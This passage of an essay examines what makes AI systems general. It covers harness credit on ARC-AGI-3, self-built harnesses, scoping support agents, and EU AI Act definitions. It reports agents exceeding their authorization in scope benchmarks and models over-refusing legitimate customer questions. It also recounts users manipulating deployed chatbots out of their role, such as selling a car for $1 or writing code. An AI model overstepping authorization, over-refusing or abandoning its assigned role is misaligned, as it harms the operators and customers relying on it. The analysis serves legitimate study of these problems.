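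Both settings are part of a harness, and people wrote them, but they contain nothing about the games. The same software would help an agent that handles a long insurance claim or a large code review. A simple way to separate general support from domain-specific instruction is to ask how much someone would have to rewrite for a different domain. They could use the adapter unchanged, but would have to rewrite nearly all of a harness that contains a strategy for exploring mazes on coloured grids.

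A comparison with the human testers also favours the adapter. They could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person under Standard conditions would be more like someone with severe amnesia who has to rely on a notebook. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* aims to give all test-takers, human or AI, the same procedure, so that none benefits from extra information. The adapter arguably comes closer to this aim, because it adds no information about the games.

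There is still a case for the Standard harness, because it makes models from different companies comparable and because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win with only its own notes. Deciding what is worth writing down is a useful ability, and the adapter doesn't test it. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them separately, a large change from the spring, when it said the official leaderboard wouldn't use a harness.

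### The dispute over AGI

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone. With the adapter, at the highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. But it said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had warned at the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

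TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely repeated comparison, which the technology news site had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra got its score in the adapter and Sol in the Standard harness. Astra's score there was 62.7%, still eight times Sol's.

TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution, though. Sol had the same kind of memory support in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Sol played the public games, which ARC Prize has described as easier than the private ones in one document and harder in another. But no plausible difference in difficulty would explain a gap of 60 points. Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and the memory support.

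A better objection to the AGI claim is that learning new games quickly is only one part of generality. According to TNW, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that Astra did no better overall than its predecessor on an index of many tests, and did worse on some, including banking support. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index a day later, so the exact ranking means little. Still, the results show that a model can outdo people at unfamiliar puzzles and do worse than its predecessor at a job businesses use models for.

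OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. A system that needs an expert to write its instructions for each occupation might outperform people in all of them and still not be "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

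### Can a model write its own harness?

If a model could prepare itself for each new domain, the argument about credit would be much weaker. ARC Prize saw signs of this when it ran Astra in another harness by the Duke researchers, which let the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Nobody had told it to expect mazes or guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

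Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether models can build a harness that works on games they weren't preparing for. They took seven models, two of them at two reasoning settings, which made nine conditions, and ran each three times. Each of the 27 runs, which they call lineages, went as follows:

1. The model received a nearly empty software project, a description of the rules and interface, and a general coding tool. It then wrote a complete harness.
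2. The same model played five development games through its harness.
3. It received its own code back with the scores, costs and full records of play, and could revise anything. It then played the five games again.
4. It had a second chance to revise the harness in the same way.

No human gave advice between the steps. The researchers then tested all three versions of each harness on twenty other games, whose results had never influenced the revisions.

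The first versions ranged from useless to nearly perfect, with scores on the held-out games between 0 and 97 and an average of 24.5. The two revisions raised the average by 8.4 points on the development games but only 2.8 points on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from a loss of 1.4 to a gain of 7.4, so the true average effect may be zero. The researchers call the difference the harness adaptation gap:

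> gap = gain on development games − gain on held-out games = 8.4 − 2.8 = 5.6 points

A gap above zero means that part of the improvement was specific to the games the model had practised on. ARC Prize saw the same problem with human engineers, so a harness that a model writes isn't automatically more general than one a person writes.

The models also seemed unable to keep a working harness unchanged. They were allowed to, but each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. One lineage's score fell from 44 points to 22. Picking whichever version had done best on the development games would have raised the average gain from 2.8 to 4.5 points, though the researchers thought of this rule only after seeing the results.

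Their results allow a rough comparison between general agents and agents that people built for the domain. All the scores below are for the public games, but the self-built harnesses played only 20 of the 25. Tycho is a harness the two researchers had built earlier with a colleague.

| Who adapted the software to the games | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the official harness) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 |
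| Nobody (retained reasoning and compaction) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3 |
| Nobody (Claude Code as sold) | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 42.8 |
| The model itself | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 |
| The model itself | Claude Opus 5 | 40.0 |
| People (Tycho) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 |
| People (Tycho) | Claude Opus 5 | 100 |

Apart from the official harness, the general setups and the self-built harnesses all score around 40, while Tycho, the human-designed harness, scores 100. The 60-point gap isn't a clean measure of what people contributed, because Tycho's designers used all the public games to choose between versions, and Tycho calls the model hundreds of times per game, while the harnesses that Opus 5 built for itself called it fewer than twenty times. A perfect score on public games also doesn't show how Tycho would do on private ones.

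The table also leaves out the strongest model, Astra. The final versions of the harnesses it built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the twenty held-out games, so Astra could mostly manage without whatever the human designers contributed for Sol. However, its training data may have included some of the public games, a possibility the researchers acknowledge for all their models.

Two other studies suggest that it matters whether the system adapts during a task or beforehand. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically improving a harness with letting a model try several times. Its main test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. Without feedback on correctness, the original harness passed 68.2% of the tasks on average, the automatically improved one passed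 67.4%, and making several attempts and letting the model choose the best one gave 72.3%. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a harness that the system revised separately for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80%. The games are unfamiliar and give constant feedback, so the system has more to learn while playing.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether agents improve over time. The agents repeatedly met 25 kinds of puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, always with new grids, and were penalized for each wrong answer or request for an example. The researchers then tested them on the same 25 kinds and on 100 they had never met. Agent harnesses with their original instructions mostly learned little or nothing.

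Lenton and colleagues then added expert guidance, which told the agent to write a program for each kind of puzzle, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. With this guidance, the model GLM-5.3 Flash reduced its penalties by 74% on the familiar puzzles but only 7% on the unfamiliar ones, and the 7% reduction could be due to chance. This was partly to be expected, since the guidance was mostly about remembering. But the researchers had hoped that agents would also save pieces of programs that are useful in many puzzles, and none did so with any measurable effect.

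Changing the weights worked better. A small model trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash reduced its penalties by 57% on familiar puzzles and 29% on unfamiliar ones. This improvement doesn't count towards promptable generality, which requires the weights to stay the same. The experiments mainly used fairly small models, so a stronger one might benefit more from the guidance.

### Generality for one user

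The instructions discussed so far came from engineers and specialists, but most prompts come from ordinary users, who differ a lot in how well they can ask. In *Your Prompt is My Command*, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023) argued that a system people operate by prompting is only as general as a particular person can make it. A system has what they call human-centred generality for a user who can effectively complete a wide range of tasks that matter to them, with the commands they would naturally use. If a user never finds the words to get the system to do a task, its ability to do that task doesn't make it more general for them.

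Their formula can be written like this:

> value for a user = sum over all tasks and prompts of P(task) × P(prompt, given the task) × value of the result

The first probability is how likely the user is to need the task, and the second is how likely they are to write that prompt for it. The value of the result accounts for the effort of writing the prompt, checking the answer and putting up with mistakes, so a correct answer can be worth little if checking it takes longer than doing the task.

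Suppose a user needs only one task, and there are two ways to ask for it. A good prompt gets a result worth 0.9 and a poor one gets a result worth 0.3. An experienced user finds the good prompt 80% of the time, and a beginner finds it 20% of the time:

- Experienced user: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- Beginner: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

The model is the same in both cases. *Levels of AGI* argues that a system should be judged by its potential, so on that view the model deserves 0.9 whoever is using it. For Schellaert and colleagues, the difference between 0.78 and 0.42 is part of what generality means. They regard these systems as extensions of a person's mind, like a notebook or calculator but far more flexible, and suggest evaluating the person and the system together. On their view, the generality would belong to the pair.

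A third person can change the result by writing a system prompt. An engineer at the camping shop has already told the model about orders, returns and the 30-day limit, so a customer's clumsy question might now get a reply worth 0.7 instead of 0.3. That would raise the beginner's value from 0.42 to 0.74, but the experienced user's only from 0.78 to 0.86. For someone who only wants to return a tent, the restricted support agent can therefore be better than the open assistant.

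This also exposes a weakness in the formula, which measures average usefulness over whatever tasks a person has. AlphaGo would get an excellent score for a user who only wants Go moves. The definition requires a wide range of tasks, but the formula doesn't reward breadth. To compare systems for breadth, someone would have to choose a population of users with varied needs, which brings back the problem of choosing a list of domains.

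### People need instructions too

The most obvious reply to the argument about credit is that people also depend on other people's instructions. We don't credit an airline employee's competence to the colleagues who explained the fare rules to her.

Comparing a prompt to the instructions given to a new employee works well when the prompt supplies facts, such as a shop's returns period. The comparison works less well when an expert has rewritten the prompt after each failure until it suited one particular model. A trainer who had to do that for only one employee would start to doubt that employee's ability.

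People also keep what they learn, and an employee who had written down a rule would probably remember that she had it. In Lenton and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.3 Flash saved a written rule for every kind of puzzle, but the harness could show it only six notes at a time and picked them without information about which puzzle was coming. The right note reached the model on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle came back.

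People also do not need instruction for everything. The volunteers at the ARC Prize testing centre worked out the games without any, although they had decades of experience with objects, screens and puzzles. Perhaps the human standard is that adults need to be told what a job involves and trained for specialised work, but can usually start on something unfamiliar without either.

Another reply is that prompts take little work to write. If an engineer can adapt a model to each new domain in an afternoon, it seems petty to deny that the model is general because it needed that help. This reply is strong for jobs the model mostly knows already, but weaker for jobs where the instructions need a specialist. In any domain, writing the prompt may also take less work than testing it, since a few lines might need hundreds of test conversations.

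If models can write the prompts, people might not be needed at all. The evidence that they can is mixed but increasingly favourable. In SkillsBench, models that wrote their own Skills did worse than with none, and the revisions in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment barely helped on new games. Yet Astra's harnesses all scored above 92 on those games without any advice from people. When a system writes and follows its own instructions, there is no good reason to credit its breadth to anyone but the system and whoever trained it.

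Subtracting scores still can't divide the credit between the instructions and the model. Lehmann and Vahdati gave two weaker models the good harnesses that Sol had built, and the weaker models did no better with them. They also gave Sol the poor harnesses that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and Sol scored close to zero. If a specialist's instructions raise a model's score from 10 to 80, the 70-point gain depends on both the instructions and the model, and the same instructions might add only 5 points to another model's score.

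A tester can measure how well a system does across many domains with one fixed set of general instructions, and how much it gains when an expert adapts them to each domain. The first measurement is a better guide to how the system will do in a domain nobody has prepared it for, while the second is closer to what a business can expect if it pays for the expert.

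## Is a support agent built on a general model still general?

A company that sets up a support agent usually wants the model to do less than it can. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) gives reliability and cost as common reasons for restricting an agent to one domain. The camping shop pays for every reply and doesn't want to be associated with bad tax advice. Its model can review Python and explain a lease, but the shop wants an agent that handles only orders, returns and product questions. Whether that agent is still general depends partly on how the shop restricts it.

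### Three kinds of restriction

The simplest way to keep a support agent on topic is to tell the model, in the shop's system prompt, to politely decline unrelated requests. This doesn't change the weights, so the model can still write Python. It will refuse a customer who asks for Python only as long as it follows that instruction.

The shop can also enforce the role with software outside the model. A filter can block off-topic messages before the model processes them, or off-topic replies before the customer sees them. Tool permissions limit what the agent can do, so one with only an order lookup and a refund tool capped at £100 can't book a flight, whatever text it produces. But even an agent with no tools could write a customer a poem or a Python function, so keeping it on topic takes a filter as well.

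The most drastic option is a model that can only do support. The shop could train a small model for that task alone, or retrain a general model until it loses its other abilities.

If purpose is what matters, all three agents are tied to one domain, because the shop intends each of them for support, even though they differ in ability and behaviour. Evidence of such intentions is easy to find. McDonald's Philippines' *Customer Care GenAI Tool Terms of Use* (2026), for example, limits the company's email tool to understanding customers' concerns, gathering information and handing over to staff.

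| Restriction | Purpose | Ability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Tied to support | Not tied | Tied as far as the model follows the instructions |
| Filters and tool permissions | Tied to support | The model isn't tied, but the whole system is if the filters work | Tied if the filters work |
| Other abilities removed or never trained | Tied to support | Tied | Tied |

Much of the table depends on how well instructions and filters work in practice, which researchers have measured.

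### How well instructions hold

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 agents, including a bank helper, a human resources helper and a medical scheduler. The researchers wrote each agent a system prompt that set out its role, what it could help with, what it had to refuse and a standard reply for everything else. They gave each agent 50 questions from its own domain and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, which it was supposed to refuse. They also tried disguised versions of the exam questions.

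Their overall score combines helpfulness with refusal:

> score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

A is the percentage of in-domain questions that the agent accepts, and R is the percentage of off-topic questions that it refuses, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, so an agent that refuses everything or accepts everything scores 0. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions and refused 98.38% of the plain off-topic ones and 63.35% of the disguised ones. Its R is therefore 80.87, and its score is 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 ÷ 179.92, or about 89.

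These are the English results for nine of the models:

| Model | In-domain accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77 |
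| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 24 |

The same kind of system prompt can therefore produce an agent that almost never leaves its role or one that hardly keeps to it. Some models kept to their role but also refused relevant questions, such as GPT-4o mini, which refused more than a third of the questions it was there to answer. That would be a serious problem for a shop. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the disguised off-topic questions but answered nearly all the plain ones, which is odd because a disguise should make them harder to spot.

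Seven of the Qwen models could answer either directly or after reasoning. Reasoning lowered the scores of five, one of them from 72 to 34, and raised the scores of the other two, one of them from 65 to 89. Lei and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes models more likely to find a justification for answering, but that doesn't explain the two that improved.

Lei and colleagues also added a reminder after each customer message, telling the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of the disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of the in-domain ones. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. So a shop can't assume that a reminder that works with one model will work with another.

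All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several stronger ones, so the best results in the table probably understate what a good system prompt can do now. The test also counted refusals, not correct answers. Llama-3.1's acceptance of a chemistry question showed that its assigned role didn't restrict it well, but not that it knew any chemistry.

### Filters and further training

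*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares instructions with stronger methods for what it calls scoping, which means getting a model to answer only the kinds of request a deployment is for. The researchers worked with three open models of seven or eight billion weights. They started each method from a system prompt that named the permitted tasks and told the model to refuse anything else.

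- **Fine-tuning** trained the model on good answers to permitted requests and on the sentence "I cannot answer that" for the others.
- **Preference training** showed the model an acceptable and an unacceptable reply to each request, and trained it to favour the acceptable one.
- **A probe** is a small separate classifier that takes the numbers computed inside the model and decides whether to accept a request. It doesn't change the model, so it is really a filter.
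- **Circuit Breakers** is a training method that keeps the model's internal processing of permitted requests as it was and pushes its processing of the others far from where it started. The replies to excluded requests then tend to break down into repetition.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B was allowed to do six kinds of text tasks, such as summarising articles and sorting reviews, and had to refuse mathematics and programming. The last column of the table covers a kind of request that was not included in the training.

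| Method | Quality on permitted tasks (0 to 1) | Permitted requests refused | Excluded requests refused | Unfamiliar requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
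| Probe | Not measured | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at its job, but worse at refusing new kinds of requests than it was with only a system prompt. It had learned to refuse mathematics and programming requests, but this didn't carry over to everything else outside its role. In other experiments, fine-tuning worked much better when the training included many kinds of requests to refuse. Circuit Breakers worked better than fine-tuning when there was little variety, but its results could vary greatly with small changes in the length of training.

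A filter that blocks off-topic messages can also turn away real customers. Suppose the camping shop gets 1,000 messages, 950 of them about camping gear and 50 about something else, and its filter makes mistakes at the same rates as the probe. It would stop about 45 of the 50 off-topic messages, but it would also block about 180 of the messages about camping gear. Those rates come from a small model doing other work, so a shop could probably do much better today, but making any filter stricter still risks turning away more real customers.

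Yunis and colleagues also compared Mistral-7B's internal representations before and after training. Circuit Breakers changed how the model represented the whole request, though much less for unfamiliar requests. Fine-tuning and preference training changed its representation of only the last part, so a model taught to refuse Python by either method still processes most of a Python question as it did before. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests that these two methods add a refusal and leave the underlying ability mostly intact.

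Newer tests cover agents that act on computers, where staying within scope means leaving certain systems or data alone. *ScopeBench* (2026) describes running every scenario once without limits, to measure what the agent can do, and once with a stated scope. Models of nearly the same capability differed significantly in how well they kept to the scope, which is a reason to doubt that support agents will stay within scope more reliably just because their models improve. Every task forced a choice between reaching the goal and respecting the scope, so agents would probably overstep less often in ordinary work.

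*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested agents in three harnesses, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. On tasks that the researchers ran three times, the agents finished without exceeding their authorization in 75.7% of single runs. The remaining runs include both violations and failures to finish. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a support agent does unrelated work, such as writing an essay. An agent that can issue refunds needs limits on both its scope and its authority.

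### Chatbots that left their role

Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* recounts the best-known early case. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based sales bot to agree to sell a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar. This was a serious failure, but the bot was still selling cars, so the case is little evidence of whether it could work in other domains.

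A month later, according to Time, a customer who couldn't find his parcel got delivery company DPD's support chatbot to tell a joke, swear and write poetry about how useless it was. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* adds that DPD soon disabled the bot. Writing poetry is unrelated to parcel delivery, though this task wasn't very demanding.

More recent cases involve harder tasks, but the evidence for them is weaker. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to answer questions unrelated to shopping. The security company Lasso found that Rufus would respond to almost any question. In one test, it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but answered a dangerous question. The report relies on Lasso, which sells AI security, and on Reddit users, though they had no obvious reason to invent the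 same weakness.

The sources disagree about whether Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write code. *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (Wright, 2026) reported that developers found in March that Pepper could answer complex coding questions and write Python. Rob Dezendorf, inspired by the viral posts and another developer's project, then released a coding tool that ran on Pepper until Chipotle changed the bot. But according to Fast Company, a Chipotle spokeswoman had said that the viral post from March was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could code. If she was right, Dezendorf's tool can't have worked. Chipotle's change to the bot suggests that people could misuse it, but Wright also says Pepper runs on an older conversation system, Amelia, and doesn't explain how that system could write Python.

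A similar claim about McDonald's was probably false. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation found no evidence for it and that McDonald's believed the screenshots were fake.

Even a real lapse by a support agent may not come from a general model. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths found its assistant, Olive, talking about its "mother". Olive uses a large language model, but a spokesperson's comments suggest that these remarks were old scripts, triggered when a customer typed something resembling a date of birth. According to Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots*, most Australian retailers still use bots that lead customers through menus by fixed rules. Those bots can't review code, whatever a customer types.

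### Is the ability only masked?

People who think the camping shop's agent is still general can point out that the shop removed none of the model's abilities. Philosophers say that packing a vase in foam masks its fragility, because the vase would break just as easily once unpacked. On this view, the system prompt masks the model's ability to write Python, and the model could use that ability again if the shop lifted the restriction.

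The opposing view is that a system's generality depends on what it does for its users, not on abilities they can't use. Someone who wants a lease explained gets no help from the shop's agent, even if the underlying model could explain it. A washing machine may contain a processor that could run a chess program, but nobody calls the machine a general-purpose computer.

The washing machine shows that a general component doesn't necessarily make a general product, but its processor needs none of its other abilities to wash shirts, while a support agent uses a great deal of what its model learned elsewhere. A customer might write in Welsh, describe a broken tent pole as "the bendy bit", or ask whether her boots will cope with Iceland in March, and a good reply takes some knowledge of languages, tents and weather. Yunis and colleagues note that deployments with a specific purpose still require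 general language understanding. The shop has restricted which requests the agent accepts much more than which abilities it uses to answer them.

The disagreement is easiest to see if we suppose the shop had a filter that never made a mistake. Customers would then get only support, so for them the agent would be narrow. On the masked ability view, it would still be general, which is useful for the shop to know, though not for customers. If the shop starts renting out bicycles, it can update the filter and add a few lines to the prompt, whereas an agent with no abilities beyond the present job might need new training. The shop's engineers use the model too, and it remains general for them.

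The view based on users has more trouble with agents that answer questions outside their role. Lei and colleagues' agents on Llama-3.1 answered about three quarters of the plain off-topic questions, while those on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about one in a thousand. If generality depends on which requests an agent takes on, the Llama agents are far more general despite their weaker model, and a shop makes its agent less general each time it stops it from answering off-topic questions. Defenders can reduce this problem by counting only competent answers, since a weak model may get a law question wrong. They would still have to accept that Rufus was a shopping assistant for most customers and close to a general assistant for a few people on Reddit. That may be true, and Schellaert and colleagues' idea of generality for a particular user leads to the same conclusion.

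On the masked ability view, a support bot that writes competent Python could do so all along, and a bot that never leaks may have the same ability. Finding out requires testing the model with the restrictions removed, as in the first run of each ScopeBench scenario, and customers can't remove them.

The two views agree that a small model trained only for support is narrow, because it does nothing else for its users and has no other abilities to hide. But such a model is harder to make than it sounds, because support conversations alone are a poor way to learn a language. Yunis and colleagues mention models trained for one field from the start, including BloombergGPT for finance, but about half of BloombergGPT's training text was general. A support model trained on a similar mixture would probably pick up some geography, arithmetic and cooking. It would still be much narrower than the model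 behind an open assistant, but the difference would be one of degree.

A general model retrained to lose its other abilities is harder to judge, because from outside it can look just like one that has only learned to refuse. Yunis and colleagues didn't try to restore the abilities that Circuit Breakers had disrupted, so their results can't show whether these were gone or only inaccessible. One test would be to train the restricted model on programming again and compare it with a similar model that had never learned to program. If the restricted model recovered after a few hundred examples and the other needed millions, most of the ability was still there. If both needed about the same amount, the shop's support agent would be narrow in ability as well as in behaviour.

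## How do laws and contracts draw the line?

Legislators and companies sometimes have to decide what counts as general, even though a shop can run a support agent without answering that question. Some laws now put duties on companies that make general models, and for several years large parts of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI depended on what counted as AGI.

### The EU's two definitions

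The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models and general-purpose systems separately, in points 63 and 66 of the European Commission's *Article 3*. These are the main parts of the definition of a model:

| Wording in point 63 | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | How developers made the model. The word "including" introduces it, so it is an example and not a condition |
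| "displays significant generality" | Breadth, with no measure attached |
| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Breadth of ability, with a standard of quality |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Nothing about the model itself. A developer can't escape the definition by selling the model inside a product |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Adaptability |

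Self-supervision means a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, as language models do. The definition leaves out models that companies use only for research, development or prototypes before putting them on the market.

Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has to be both broad and adaptable, because "and" joins the conditions. By contrast, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts a model as general-purpose if people can adapt it to many tasks, even if it can't do them yet. The difference could matter for AlphaFold 3. Developers can build it into many drug research programs, so it is adaptable, but it's debatable whether its predictions amount to a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's definition doesn't mention domains, so work within one field might be enough.

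The definition doesn't mention prompts either. A model that reviews code competently only after an engineer has written it a long prompt is arguably still "capable" of doing so. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarizes the definition as covering models that can be deployed for various purposes.

Point 66 defines a general-purpose system as one that uses a general-purpose model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes", both when people use it directly and when developers build it into other systems. *Recital 100*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, adds that the system must get this capability from the model. So a system built on a general-purpose model doesn't automatically count as general-purpose, whereas under the 2025 safety report it did.

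The camping shop's agent probably isn't a general-purpose AI system. It serves one purpose, and no developer could build it into much else. The Act attributes capability to the system, which includes the shop's instructions and filters. The argument that those instructions only mask the model's abilities therefore applies better to the model than to the agent. An agent that answers most off-topic questions would be harder to classify.

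### Compute as a shortcut

Point 63 doesn't give developers a way to check whether a model has "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicator. A model is probably general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. FLOP are individual calculations, such as additions and multiplications.

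The Commission chose compute because it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb for language models shows how:

> training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed in training

GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is three times the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission considers typical for a model with a billion weights and a lot of training data. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its draft, but decided that the models below 10^23 were unrepresentative because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

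Language is on the list because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It admits that compute is an imperfect proxy, and the indicator can be wrong in either direction. These are some of its examples:

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
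| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Model that only makes music from text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Model that only simulates weather | 10^24 | No | No |

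Compute is therefore a shortcut for judging what a model can competently do, which is the deciding factor. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less compute also counts if it can do a wide range of tasks.

The music example is difficult to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of images. The Commission accepts that image generators may be general-purpose because they can make a wide range of visual outputs. But a music generator can produce a lullaby, an advertising jingle and a funeral march, whose uses differ as much as those of a logo and a landscape painting. In its guidelines, the Commission doesn't explain why only the image generator's range counts as a wide range of distinct tasks. The answer again depends on how domains are divided, which here determines who has legal duties.

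### When a change makes a new provider

The Act puts the duties for a model on its provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. A business that modifies somebody else's model can also become a provider, but the Commission thinks this should happen only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of this is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the business can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for the models with the greatest risks.

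Suppose the camping shop fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on 50,000 past conversations of 500 tokens each. One training pass over them takes about 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 2.5 × 10^7, or 10^18 FLOP. The fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times as much. A system prompt uses no training compute, so writing one can't make the shop a provider by this route. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present.

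According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines apply the threshold only to downstream actors. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Act still treats the result as the same model.

The one-third rule is a strange test for changes that make a model narrower. A method that destroys most of a model's abilities might use very little compute, so a business that applied it wouldn't reach the threshold. If the business did use enough compute to reach it, the modified model might no longer be general-purpose, in which case these duties wouldn't apply.

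The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has had the power to enforce model providers' duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but left points 63 and 66 unchanged.

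### What the camping shop owes

Suppose Fernhill Outdoor sells to customers in Ireland and builds its agent on a model it uses through the developer's interface. The developer is the model's provider. According to the European Commission, the provider's duties include keeping technical documentation for the authorities, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. It must also give businesses like Fernhill enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

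Fernhill is the system's provider because it developed the agent and runs it under its own name. It is also the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their own authority. Its duties are light. It must make sure that customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and that software can detect the agent's text as AI-generated. It must also help its staff learn about AI, although since July it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If Fernhill had bought a finished agent from a vendor, the vendor would normally be the provider.

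All of this depends mainly on the agent's intended purpose, not on whether it is a general-purpose system. Under the Act, the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation determine that purpose. This is the purpose reading of generality, and it has large consequences if Fernhill gives the agent a new job.

Suppose the shop adds a few lines to the system prompt and has the agent screen job applicants. The Act lists employment among its high-risk areas, including recruitment tools that filter or evaluate candidates. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2024) notes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. But the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants by their abilities almost certainly does.

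| | Customer support | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Duties for general-purpose models | The same, plus a written agreement to give Fernhill the information and access it needs |
| Fernhill as provider of the system | Tell customers it is an AI and mark its text | Also manage risks, check data, keep records, arrange human oversight and assess conformity before use |
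| Main rules apply from | August 2026, with four more months for marking the text of older systems | 2 December 2027 |

If Fernhill had bought the agent from a vendor, changing its purpose in this way would make Fernhill the provider. Under the July amendments, the vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but would have to share documentation, explain known weaknesses and allow testing. The vendor can avoid these duties if it has clearly specified, for example in the contract, that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

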